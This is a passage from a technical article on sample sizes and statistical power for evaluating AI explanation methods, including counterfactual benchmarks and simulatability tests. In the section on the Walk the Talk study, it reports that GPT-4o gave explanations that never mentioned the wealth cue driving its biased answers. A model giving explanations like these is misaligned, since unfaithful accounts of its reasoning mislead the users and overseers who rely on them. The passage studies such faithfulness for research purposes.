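A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models. None was larger than 4.8 points, and all fell within the benchmark's ten-point margin.

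Evaluators have to set the margin before they see the results, or they can choose one that fits. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, instead reports the narrowest margin that its data support. In the 100-example case above, that margin would be a little over nine points.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model, one made smaller so that it needs less compute, was as good as the original. In none of the 16 had the researchers set a margin in advance for how much worse the compressed model could score. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The two models had identical scores in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right.

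In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed models scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 questions but disagreed on 17.7% of them. Singh calculates that establishing equivalence within two points would take 2,730 questions. That is too few, because the formula accounts for failure in only one of the two tests. The actual power would be about 60%. Lakens's formula gives roughly 3,780 questions.

### Comparing many methods

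A study of k methods has k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare. Ten methods make 45 pairs, and if all ten are equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level produces more than two false positives on average. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) describes as dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, but reaching the stricter threshold takes more examples.

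| Methods | Pairs | Threshold per test | Examples to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 626 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.83% | 966 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.11% | about 1,340 |

These figures assume 20% disagreement and 80% power for each pair. An evaluator who planned for two methods and then tested ten on the same 626 examples would have 32% power to detect each five-point difference.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a comparison of 37 models, which make 666 pairs. With 100 paired observations, correcting for multiple comparisons raised the smallest difference the study could detect with 80% power from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.28 after correction would take almost three times as many observations. The study used the Holm correction, which applies the full Bonferroni threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the rest. Holm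 gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant differences, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

Running fewer tests gives a larger reduction in the number of examples needed. If the study compares each of nine new methods only with one established baseline, it runs nine tests instead of 45 and needs about 1,040 examples. The evaluator must choose the baseline before seeing the scores.

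### Raters and repeated outputs

McNemar's test treats each pass or fail as fixed, but some would change with a new output or a different rater. If a method had an 80% chance of passing each example, two runs would disagree on an average of 32% of examples. These disagreements raise q without changing d, so the study needs more examples.

If the evaluator averages several outputs per example to reduce this noise, the scores become graded and the permutation test applies. Averaging can improve precision considerably. Wang gives the example of a model that scores 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A gap must reach about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and about 8 in a paired one. Pairing and averaging together lower this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

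Comparing methods is harder still when raters' judgements are also the standard for scoring them. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, simulated two systems and a group of human raters, each giving five responses to each of 1,000 items. They found that variation among the responses had a large effect on p-values, and that the choice of metric and resampling method mattered most when the systems performed similarly.

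*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) used simulations fitted to real ratings of offensive and toxic text to study how to divide a fixed number of ratings across items. When the score was the average distance between a model's response and the raters' average, fewer items with more ratings each gave lower p-values. Even with 1,000 items, a significant result required at least 25 raters per item. When the score was the share of items on which one model came closer, more items with fewer ratings each worked better.

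The first result seems to contradict the usual advice to collect more examples. This is probably because averaging only a few ratings leaves so much noise that it accounts for most of the measured distance, even for a perfect model. Collecting more ratings per item reduces the noise in each distance, while adding items does not. These simulations compared a near-ideal model with a slightly distorted copy and treated all ratings as independent, so 25 is not a general rule. A small pilot in which several people rate each explanation would show whether a study has this problem.

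### How often studies have enough power

In 2020, Card, Henderson and colleagues, in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the power of experiments in natural language processing. For GLUE, then a leading set of language benchmarks, they collected reported improvements from 14 papers and used the predictions of ten strong models to estimate how often models agree. They then calculated the smallest improvement each test set could detect with 80% power. For the three smallest sets this exceeded the average improvement that papers had claimed:

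| Test set | Examples | Detectable improvement | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |

They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons they collected had adequate power. Studies with human ratings looked worse. Among 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three raters per item. In simulations with typical variation among raters, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only for differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

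Those models are long out of date, but *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons of compressed and full models are still routinely underpowered. In Singh's collection, 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones could neither detect a difference nor establish equivalence within two points. The newer compressed models were closer to their originals, which makes any remaining difference harder to detect.

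There is less evidence about explanation research, and it mostly concerns reporting. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews studies that gave people heatmaps of the image regions behind a model's output, and notes that requiring a statistical analysis would have eliminated almost half of them. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a survey by Peters and colleagues in which most user studies didn't justify their sample size. Suh and colleagues found 128 papers with human evaluations, 13 of which didn't report how many people took part. Nobody can calculate the power of these studies without such details.

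### Planning without knowing the true difference

All of these calculations require knowing the true difference, which is what the study is supposed to find out.

An evaluator can instead use the smallest difference that would change a decision. If method A takes ten times as much computing as method B, a team might switch to A only for a gain of at least five points. A study with 80% power to detect a five-point gain will often miss a gain of two, but the team wouldn't have acted on that gain anyway. Gelman and Carlin warn that a difference chosen for its importance may be larger than the true one, leaving the study with less power than planned. This is a problem if the aim is to learn whether any difference exists, but it matters much less for a decision, as long as the evaluator doesn't inflate the threshold to justify a small dataset.

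Pilot data are better for estimating the disagreement rate, q, than the difference between two methods. A difference found in a small pilot is very noisy, and the pilots that lead to full studies tend to be those that happened to look promising. The disagreement rate is less prone to this selection bias, but it is still uncertain. If two methods disagree on eight of 40 pilot examples, the Wilson interval for q runs from 10% to 35%, and detecting a five-point difference would take anywhere from about 330 to 1,090 examples, so 626 is only a rough estimate.

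When the design is too complicated for a formula, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The evaluator writes a program that generates artificial datasets with an assumed difference, the expected disagreement rate and any variation between sources or raters, then applies the planned test to several thousand of them. The power is the share of datasets that give a significant result in the right direction. Repeating this for a range of differences shows which ones the study could detect. For user studies of explanations, *OpenHEXAI* (2024) bases its power analyses on responses from an earlier benchmark study, which gives a more realistic estimate of how much people vary.

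When the number of examples is fixed, the same calculation gives the smallest difference a comparison is likely to detect. Kostrzewa and Zięba had about 60 eligible Breast Cancer cases per model. If two methods disagreed on 20% of them, a pass/fail comparison on one model would have 80% power only for differences of about 16 percentage points or more. Calculating this before running the evaluation leaves time to find more examples or compare fewer methods.

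## How firm are rankings from benchmarks of counterfactual text pairs?

Benchmarks of counterfactual texts hold thousands of texts and give each explanation a graded error, which carries more information than a pass or a fail. This seems to address the shortage of examples, but two of these benchmarks, CEBaB and LIBERTy, rank the same kinds of method in opposite orders.

### From a pair of texts to a score

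Write f(x) for the list of probabilities that a classifier gives to the possible answers when it reads text x, and let x′ be the other text in the counterfactual pair, with good service instead of bad, say. The individual causal concept effect is the change in the output:

effect = f(x′) − f(x).

If E(x) is an explanation method's estimate of this effect, the method's error is the average distance over all N pairs:

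error = (1/N) Σ distance[f(x′) − f(x), E(x)].

Abraham and colleagues measure the distance between the actual effect of an edit and a method's prediction of it in three ways. Suppose a classifier's probabilities for one to five stars are (0, 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3) for the original review and (0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0) for the edited one. The effect is (0.2, 0.5, 0.1, −0.5, −0.3), and a method predicts (0.1, 0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.2). The Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, is 0.32. The second measure treats the two lists as arrows and compares only their lengths, 0.80 and 0.49, for an error of 0.31. The third, cosine distance, compares only their directions, and ranges from 0 for the same direction, through 1 for unrelated directions, to 2 for opposite ones. Here it is 0.005, so the method gets the direction almost exactly right but badly underestimates the size.

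The reference effect is an estimate. A reviewer could praise the service in many ways, and the classifier might respond a little differently to each, but the benchmark usually has only one edited text. CEBaB has two edits of the same review with the same goal in 176 cases. Human ratings of the two edits usually differ by no more than one star, but even that variation is noise that no explanation method could predict.

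### What CEBaB's error bars cover

Abraham and colleagues used CEBaB, with its 15,089 real and edited reviews, to test a simple matching baseline against six other methods. To predict the effect of better service, the baseline finds another real review with good service and the same values for food, noise and ambiance, and runs the classifier on that. These are the errors for explaining BERT (lower is better):

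| Method | How it estimates an effect | Euclidean | Cosine | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching baseline | Uses a real review with the desired concept values | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple model of the output from the concept labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | Erases traces of the concept from the model's internal representation | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with each value | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
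| TCAV | Measures sensitivity to a concept's direction inside the model | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CausaLM | Trains a copy of the model to ignore the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit for the prediction among the concepts | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | Takes the difference between two random outputs | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The baseline beats most of the other methods, but a different method scores best on each distance. Euclidean distance also favors methods that predict very small effects. TCAV nearly ties with the baseline on that measure, although its cosine distance of 1.00 means its predicted directions are no better than random.

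Each score is an average over five copies of BERT trained with different seeds, and the standard deviations across those copies are at most 0.03. All five copies were tested on the same reviews, so the standard deviations don't measure how much the scores would vary with a different set of reviews.

The margin of error can be estimated roughly. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) reports a test split of 1,688 texts, or 11% of the total. If the split contains the same share of CEBaB's 9,768 pairs, it has about 1,100, from some 270 source reviews. With an intraclass correlation of 0.4 between pairs from the same review, these would give about as much information as 500 independent pairs. If the difference between two methods' errors has a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% margin on the mean difference is about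 0.04. INLP's lead of 0.02 over the baseline in cosine distance could then easily be chance, while S-Learner's lead of 0.07 in Euclidean distance probably isn't. The correlation and the standard deviation are assumptions, but anyone with the per-pair errors could replace them with measured values.

Results for a single concept are much less certain. Abraham and colleagues count pairs only for all splits together, so the number in the test split must be estimated. A proportional share of the 208 pairs that compare a complaint about noise with no mention of it would be about 23. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin for this comparison is about ±0.17, which is more than the whole range from S-Learner to CausaLM in the Euclidean column. The largest comparison, between bad food and no mention of food, would have about 147 test pairs and a margin under ±0.07.

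Small groups of pairs can also make an overall score less precise. Gat and colleagues average the errors within each of 24 concept changes, counting each direction separately, and give the 24 averages equal weight. The two smallest comparisons, both about noise, contain 5% of the pairs. If errors vary equally in every comparison, these two contribute about 42% of the final score's variance. Equal weights suit someone who cares equally about every concept, but they reduce the precision to that of a dataset with 28% fewer pairs.

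### Where model-written texts win

Gat and colleagues compared matching with the more direct approach of having a language model rewrite the review with the desired change. Both approaches replace the missing text x′ with a substitute, s, and predict the effect f(s) − f(x). When the benchmark subtracts this from the reference effect, f(x′) − f(x), the f(x) terms cancel, and the Euclidean error is the distance between f(x′) and f(s). A substitute therefore scores well if the classifier's output for it is close to its output for x′.

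They explained five classifiers and averaged the errors over all three distances. They also tried averaging the predictions from ten substitutes instead of relying on one:

| Source of the substitute | One substitute | Ten substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on CEBaB's human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, without examples in the prompt | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matcher trained on model-written counterfactuals | 0.52 | 0.46 |
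| Matching baseline from CEBaB | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matcher trained to predict the star rating | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generation performs much better than matching. Among the matchers, the number of substitutes matters about as much as the method. Ten random reviews do better than one carefully chosen match (0.54 against 0.58, where lower is better), because averaging smooths out the quirks of individual reviews. A study that gave one matcher ten substitutes and another only one would mostly measure the effect of that difference.

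### Where matching wins

Toker and colleagues doubted that human edits were the right standard. For LIBERTy, published in January 2026, they instead built artificial datasets in which they knew how every text was produced. One contains interviews with nurses, and the classifier predicts whether the nurse will experience workplace violence. The others contain patients' descriptions of their symptoms and job applicants' personal statements.

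In the nursing data, an equation computes each concept from its causes plus random noise. The nurse's department, for example, is the sum of 0.5 for a man or 0 for a woman, 0.4 times a code for race, a constant 0.4, and noise, rounded to a whole number. Take a Hispanic woman (race code 1) whose noise is 0.3. Her total is 1.1, which rounds to 1, the intensive care unit. To create the counterfactual, the program changes her gender but keeps her noise. The total becomes 1.6, which rounds to 2, so the nurse now works in psychiatry. GPT-4o writes both interviews from the concept values, using the same template and invented personal details, with its randomness turned off.

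Changing gender in LIBERTy can also change other things, as it might in real life, whereas CEBaB's editors changed only one thing in each edit.

Here are the average errors over five explained models. The matchers averaged three candidates per case.

| Method | Workplace violence | Disease detection | CV screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Matcher trained to predict the label | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
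| Matching baseline from CEBaB | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Matching on general sentence similarity | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The label-trained matcher, which was no better than random reviews on CEBaB, is now the best method on every dataset. Generation ranks last of these five methods on two of the three datasets. But it beats matching by general similarity on the workplace data, and when GPT-4o is the model being explained, generation has the lowest error on CV screening (0.43, against 0.50 for the label-trained matcher).

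LIBERTy's second measure, order-faithfulness, checks whether a method ranks effects in the right order. The version for whole datasets uses very few comparisons. Seven workplace concepts make only 21 pairs, so each pair in the wrong order lowers the score by nearly five percentage points. For GPT-4o, generation and the label-trained matcher each order 20 of the 21 pairs correctly, and CEBaB's baseline orders 17. More texts would make the reference ranking more reliable, but there would still be only 21 pairs to score.

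### Could the reversal be chance?

Toker and colleagues report their errors without error bars. Each source text supplies about three pairs, so the design effect is 1 + 2ρ. The effective sizes below set ρ to each of the two correlations that Qiu measured on other tasks and to a value between them.

| | Pairs | Source texts | ρ = 0.04 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | 1,317 | about 439 | 1,219 | 732 | 531 |
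| Disease detection | 932 | about 311 | 863 | 518 | 376 |
| CV screening | 998 | about 334 | 924 | 554 | 402 |

If ρ is 0.4 and the difference between two methods' errors again has a standard deviation of 0.5, the margins are around 0.04. The label-trained matcher leads generation by 0.15, 0.31 and 0.17, so chance is a very poor explanation for these gaps. An error on this scale can't exceed about 1.6, so the standard deviation of a difference can't either. Even under the most pessimistic assumptions, where the standard deviation is at that maximum and all three pairs from a source give identical results, the gap of 0.31 on disease detection would be more than three standard errors.

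Generation and general-similarity matching differ by only 0.04 on the workplace data and 0.02 on CV screening, gaps too small to establish reliably with these samples. The choice of prompt makes about as much difference. Toker and colleagues describe the prompt they used for generation as the best of four, but in their results on CV screening another prompt has a lower error, 0.54 against 0.57.

The margins for single concept changes are wider here too. The seven workplace concepts have two to four values each, which allows 56 different changes. Each change has about 24 pairs on average.

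### What else could explain it?

The error of generation rises from about 0.3 on CEBaB to an average of 0.55 on LIBERTy. The error of CEBaB's matching baseline changes less, from 0.49 on CEBaB with ten matches to 0.45 on LIBERTy with three. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, since CEBaB's classifiers choose among five answers and LIBERTy's among three. Still, something about LIBERTy seems to make generated texts worse substitutes.

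Toker and colleagues think the cause is editing. People who write counterfactuals for CEBaB change as few words as they can, and so do language models. A model can therefore score well by making similarly small edits, even if it doesn't correctly predict the effects of the change. LIBERTy works out those effects and then regenerates the whole text, so minimal edits don't resemble its references. The texts that the matchers retrieve come from the same process as the references.

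One result from CEBaB fits this account well. T5, a small model trained on edits by CEBaB's own workers, was the best generator there, ahead of the far larger ChatGPT.

Gat and colleagues also built a second benchmark from tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change, with concepts such as the writer's age and job. GPT-4 wrote the reference texts, yet ChatGPT's rewrites still beat the best matcher, by 0.39 to 0.59. Generation can therefore beat matching even when humans didn't write the references. But GPT-4 produced them by editing, so the difference between editing and regenerating could still matter. The matchers were also at a disadvantage because they could only use tweets about a different subject from the original.

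One of at least two rival explanations is that different models wrote the texts. GPT-4o wrote both LIBERTy's reference texts and the texts available for matching, while Gemini wrote the generated counterfactuals. If the classifiers respond to GPT-4o's style, matching has an advantage unrelated to cause and effect.

Second, the winning matcher's similarity to one of the five explained models exaggerates the reversal. Both are DeBERTa models trained to predict the same label, so they probably treat the same texts as similar. For that explained model, the matcher's error is only 0.16, against 0.50 for generation. For GPT-4o, which had no such training, the matcher's lead shrinks to about 0.1. The similarity can't explain the whole reversal, because CEBaB's original baseline also beats generation on all three LIBERTy datasets.

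The tasks also differ. LIBERTy's texts average more than 300 words and its causal graphs have at least eight concepts, whereas CEBaB has short reviews and four concepts. In a long text, a minimal edit to one concept may leave other clues to its old value.

Comparing the two benchmarks as they stand can't separate these explanations, because the benchmarks differ in too many ways. A better test would keep LIBERTy's source texts and classifiers and add a second set of references, written by people editing the sources as in CEBaB. If generation wins when scored against the edits but loses when scored against the regenerated texts, Toker and colleagues are right about editing. If it loses in both cases, the length or complexity of the texts is a likelier cause. Having GPT-4o produce the rewrites instead of Gemini would test the effect of the writer. With a standard deviation of 0.5, either test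 would need only about 50 source texts, with one change each, for 80% power to detect a gap of 0.2.

Both rankings could also be correct, because the benchmarks measure different effects and a method can be good at measuring one and poor at measuring the other. For example, testing whether a hiring model reacts to the word "she" requires an edit that changes nothing else. To test how the model treats women, including any differences in education and experience that come with gender, the edit must change those details too.

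### Borrowing strength from similar examples

When a group of examples is too small to give a precise score, an evaluator can let it borrow information from other groups. A hierarchical model does this by treating the groups as related. Suppose that the true averages of the groups vary around an overall average with standard deviation τ, and that one group's observed average has standard error s. The pooled estimate is

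w × (the group's own average) + (1 − w) × (the overall average), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The 23 or so noise pairs in CEBaB's test split give a standard error of 0.083, so w is 0.59 if τ is 0.1. If a method has an error of 0.70 on these pairs and 0.50 overall, the pooled estimate is 0.62. The same observed error on 147 food pairs would move only to 0.68, because the estimate from a larger group is more precise. Pooling makes the estimates more stable but can hide a group that really is unusual.

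*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to explanations that language models write for their own answers. It used 30 questions from a test of social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. GPT-4o produced altered versions of each question, and the model under study answered every version 50 times. The bias test alone required 14,900 responses per model, all from the same 30 questions.

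The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation, across its concepts, between each concept's estimated causal effect and the estimated share of explanations that cite it as a reason. The causal effect is measured by how far the distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes. The score is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that most affect the answers.

In one bias question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale, and GPT-4o must choose which of them is incompetent. The men's wealth had a large effect on the answers (0.64), but GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned wealth. They always mentioned the men's tasks, which had almost no effect (0.03). The event the men had signed up for had little effect and was never mentioned. Across these three concepts, the correlation between effect and mention rate is −0.50, but three points are too few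 for a reliable correlation. The hierarchical model pulls this score towards GPT-4o's average of 0.56 on the bias questions, giving −0.34 with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28.

Pooling happens at two stages, each with its own assumption. When Matton and colleagues estimate the causal effects, they assume that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. For example, a model whose answer to one question is affected by gender will probably be affected by it in others, sometimes towards the man and sometimes towards the woman.

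This assumption had to be stronger because the sample was small. GPT-4o had sorted the concepts in the bias questions into 40 categories, many with only a few members. Race, for example, appears in only six of the 30 questions, so there was little to pool. Matton and colleagues merged the 40 categories into three: identity, behaviour and context. Gender, race and wealth are now assumed to share one typical effect size. If a model reacts strongly to gender and hardly at all to wealth, pooling will tend to understate the effect of gender and overstate that of wealth. Having 50 responses per version reduces this distortion, since the estimates can then depend more on the data than on the assumption.

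At the second stage, they assume that the faithfulness scores of individual questions vary around the model's average with a standard deviation of 1. They fixed this number in advance, and it largely determines the precision of their results. With 30 questions and their mild prior on the average, the 90% interval can't be much narrower than ±1.645/√31, or ±0.30. Five of the six intervals they report for whole datasets have half-widths between 0.29 and 0.32. (The sixth stops at 1, the highest possible correlation.)

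A quantity between −1 and 1 can have a standard deviation of at most 1, so these intervals are probably wider than necessary. Estimating the standard deviation from the 30 questions instead would probably narrow the intervals and pull the scores of single questions more strongly towards the average.

To check whether 30 questions were enough, Matton and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples at each of several sizes from 5 to 30 questions. With 15 or more questions, each model's average score moved by no more than 0.03, so they concluded that the results were fairly robust to sample size. But an average over 1,000 resamples of the same 30 questions should stay close to the original score whatever their size. The spread of the resampled scores is a better indication of how much the score might change with another 30 questions.

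On the bias questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The order is uncertain because each score has an interval of about ±0.3, though a paired comparison on the shared questions might be more precise.

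## How many questions and observers does a prediction test need?

A prediction test, unlike Matton and colleagues' score, needs an observer, who may be a person or another model. The observer sees the model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a related one, first without the explanation and then with it.

Researchers call a model simulatable if an observer can predict its behaviour, so the improvement is known as the simulatability gain:

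gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

An observer who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation).

A normalized gain of 1 means the explanation removed every remaining error, and 0 means it didn't help. A negative value means it made the predictions worse.

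### Language models as observers

Mayne and colleagues used this measure on the explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets, and five language models served as observers. Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalized gains from 11% to 37%. Here are five of the models:

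| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Gain | Normalized gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 3.8 points | 11.0% | 9.1–13.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3% | 7.4 points | 24.2% | 21.8–26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 7.4 points | 28.4% | 25.6–30.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 9.6 points | 34.7% | 32.3–37.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 10.8 points | 36.5% | 34.3–39.0% |

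Qwen 3 4B and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same gain to one decimal place. Claude's normalized gain is higher because the observers made fewer errors about it to begin with.

### Why the ratio is noisy

Suppose an observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 76% with them, and that 15% of the predictions change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The gain is 0.06, and the normalized gain is 0.06/0.30, or 0.20. For n paired predictions, the standard error of the gain is √((0.15 − 0.06²)/n), which is 0.012 for 1,000 pairs and 0.038 for 100. Dividing by 0.30 gives standard errors of 0.04 and 0.13 for the normalized gain, so its 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.28 with 1,000 pairs and from −0.05 to 0.45 with 100.

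This calculation treats the 70% as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in it makes the interval slightly narrower here (−0.03 to 0.43 with 100 pairs), because a sample with more errors at the start also has more errors that the explanation can correct.

Normalized gain gets noisier as the observer gets better, so a stronger observer is not always a better choice for a small test. At a starting accuracy of 90%, a normalized gain of 0.20 is only two points of accuracy. If 5% of predictions change, the margin of error with 1,000 pairs is ±0.14 instead of ±0.08, and getting back to ±0.08 would take about three times as many pairs.

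In the first example, an evaluator needs about 325 pairs for 80% power to show that the explanation helps. Telling two explanation methods apart takes many more pairs. If their normalized gains are 0.20 and 0.25, the accuracies they produce differ by only 1.5 percentage points. Even if just 10% of pairs are predicted correctly with one method but not the other, detecting that 1.5-point difference takes about 3,500 pairs.

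### What one dataset can show

A single dataset of 1,000 pairs can be enough to establish a large effect. On Moral Machines, a set of dilemmas about self-driving cars, explanations from Gemma 3 12B made observers' predictions worse, with a normalized gain of −30% (interval −45% to −17%). Across all seven datasets, the model's normalized gain was 34% (interval 31% to 36%). The Moral Machines interval is about five times as wide. Having a seventh of the pairs accounts for a factor of 2.6, and a higher starting accuracy may account for some of the rest.

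Detecting smaller effects requires the pooled data. To test whether any sensible explanation of an answer would work as well as the model's own, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by between 1.7 and 4.3 points of normalized gain. The smallest advantage, 1.7 points for the Gemma 3 family, had an interval from 0.9 to 2.6. On a single dataset, the margin of error would grow from about ±0.9 to ±2.3 points, and the interval would include zero.

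This small effect matters more for faithfulness than the large one. The Gemma 3 models scored 35.0% with their own explanations and 33.2% with replacements, so most of the benefit came from content that another model could have written. Only the remaining 1.8 percentage points are evidence that a model has special information about its own decisions.

Measuring the rate of rare failures also takes many pairs. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened with 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's explanations, with an interval from 5.7% to 7.1%. A test with 100 pairs would find about six such cases, giving a Wilson interval from 3% to 12%.

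Pooling doesn't show how well explanations would work on a new kind of task. Average normalized gains ranged from 6.0% on Moral Machines to 42.8% on a diabetes dataset. If the seven datasets were a random sample of possible tasks, that spread alone would give their average a margin of error of at least ten points. Mayne and colleagues also tried 2,013 pairs from a test of social bias. Qwen 3 32B scored 9.4% on these pairs, against 35.6% on the original seven datasets, and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9% against 34.9%. A language model generated the new pairs, which may explain part of the drop, but both scores are far outside the pooled intervals.

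### A follow-up with shorter reasoning

Later in the year, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues applied the same test to three small models before and after training them to reason more briefly (*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, 2026). They used the same seven datasets and three of the five observers. Their observers read the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before answering, instead of an explanation written for the user.

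Before the training, the three models had normalized gains of 30% to 38%, so the main finding held up. Qwen 3 8B scored 29.2% in the first study and 29.9% in the second. The match is probably partly luck, because Mayne and colleagues found that chains of thought scored lower than explanations written for the user, while leaving out the two strongest observers tends to raise the score.

After the training, the score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 trained versions, by between 3.5 and 18.2 points. Most of these losses came more from the models' answers becoming less consistent than from their reasoning getting worse. If a model gives different answers to the same question, even a perfect explanation can't make it fully predictable. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured this limit by sampling ten answers to each question and scoring an ideal observer who always guessed the most common one. In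 the worst case, a version of Olmo 3 7B, the ideal observer's normalized gain fell from 73% to 47%, and the actual score fell from 38% to 20%. Without the repeated answers, this drop would have looked like a decline in the quality of the reasoning.

The pooled changes also hide large movements in both directions. Another trained version of Olmo 3 7B fell from 76.7% to 11.8% on the diabetes questions. On a bank marketing dataset, some versions of Qwen 3 4B improved by about 20 points.

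Explanations raised the observers' accuracy overall, but when the related question made the model change its answer, reading the original models' reasoning lowered accuracy by two or three points. The overall gain must therefore have come from cases where the answer stayed the same. Mayne and colleagues report a compatible result. Without explanations, their observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut that to between 12% and 20%. Explanations may help largely by making observers less likely to predict changes that don't happen. An evaluator who wants to know whether explanations reveal what would change an answer should report results separately for pairs where the answer changed, and needs enough of those pairs for a precise result.

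### Tests with people

Keane and colleagues found in 2021 that researchers had tested only 21% of 100 counterfactual explanation methods on users, and had compared only seven with another method in a user study. Many of the studies had few participants or poor statistics. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) also identify unbalanced test materials as a fault.

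*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), an early and unusually careful study with people, tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, giving 39 tests and 2,166 responses. Each test covered one method on either film reviews or census records, and had 16 or 32 questions. In the counterfactual version, people saw an input, the classifier's output and an edited input, and predicted the output for the edited one. Half the edits changed the output, so always predicting "no change" would score 50%.

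Participants averaged 63% before they saw any explanations. The changes afterwards were:

| Method | What it shows | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | A similar known example | +9.5 points | 1.0 to 18.1 |
| Composite | A combination of the other four | +7.4 points | −2.0 to 16.7 |
| Anchor | A rule that usually fixes the output | +5.7 points | −2.3 to 13.6 |
| LIME | Weights for words or features | +5.3 points | −5.3 to 15.8 |
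| Decision Boundary | Edits that lead to a different output | +2.5 points | −9.1 to 14.1 |

Only the Prototype result is significant. With intervals this wide, the study has 80% power to detect true gains of 11 to 17 points, depending on the method. The largest gain that Mayne and colleagues found with model observers was 10.8 points, so a study of this size would probably miss most effects like theirs.

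Even the statistically significant results are weak evidence. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, grouping the same responses first by type of data and then by type of test. Two have p-values below 5% (1.4% and 3.2%), and we would expect one such result by chance if no explanation helped. Hase and Bansal also urge caution because the confidence intervals are so wide.

A larger and more recent study by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, had mixed results. In it, 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI. One group saw no explanation, and another saw how much each feature mattered. The other two saw counterfactuals, one with a single value for each feature and the other with a range of values. In the first 20 trials, people saw the AI's price and estimated the true one. The next 20 were the prediction test, in which they had to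 predict the AI's price without seeing it. The groups did not differ significantly on that test.

In the first 20 trials, the group shown ranges made smaller errors than the group without explanations, by 0.164 standard deviations on a transformed scale. The single-value group's advantage was 0.123 and not significant. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.07, which gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.03 to 0.30 for ranges and −0.01 to 0.26 for single values. The gap of 0.04 between the two kinds of counterfactual is much too small to show which is better. Röber and colleagues claim in their abstract that the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations" over the other types, but they acknowledge in their discussion that the explanation types didn't differ significantly.

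They mention a power analysis but not the effect it was meant to detect, so readers can't tell how large a difference the prediction test was likely to miss. *Explanation Navigator*, which tested other kinds of explanation, does report the effect it assumed, f = 0.25, where f is the spread of the group averages divided by the spread of scores within a group. With three groups, this means a gap of 0.53 to 0.61 standard deviations between the best and the worst. Like most power analyses for user studies, that calculation treats each participant as one observation and doesn't account for how many questions they answered.

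### Participants and questions are both samples

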